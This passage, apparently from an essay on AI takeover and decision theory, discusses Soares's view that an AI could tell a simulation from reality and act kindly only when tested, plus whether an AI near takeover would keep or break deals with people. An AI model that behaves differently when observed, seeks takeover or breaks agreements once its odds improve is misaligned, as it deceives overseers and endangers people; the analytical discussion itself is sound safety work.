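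Soares thinks the AI would know when it was in the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation. An updating AI would then have no reason to consider the worlds where people reward it, just as an updating agent has no reason to pay after seeing heads in counterfactual mugging. An updateless AI would still count those worlds, so the reply is stronger if the AI follows UDT. But the reply works only if people in those worlds correctly predict what the AI would do in reality. If the AI can recognise a simulation, it can be kind there and ruthless in reality, and the people who reward it will have learned nothing about how it acts in reality.

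Soares also points out that anyone who could offer such an AI a universe's resources would want many other things in return, so the trade might not include sparing people. He expects the AI to ignore punishment of simulated AIs for being ruthless, because that would amount to a threat. The reply gives some reason to hope that an updateless AI might give up the small share of resources needed to spare people, but this depends on accurate predictions and on someone being willing to offer resources in return.

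People have more to offer an AI that isn't sure it could take over. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI strong enough to attempt a takeover, but not to guarantee one, might accept a deal. The controller with the bounded utility function could accept one if it thought a takeover would probably fail. An updating AI might break the deal once its chances improved. An updateless AI would have a reason to keep it, but only if people would have refused to deal with an AI that was going to cheat. To do that, people would again need to be able to tell which AIs would cheat.
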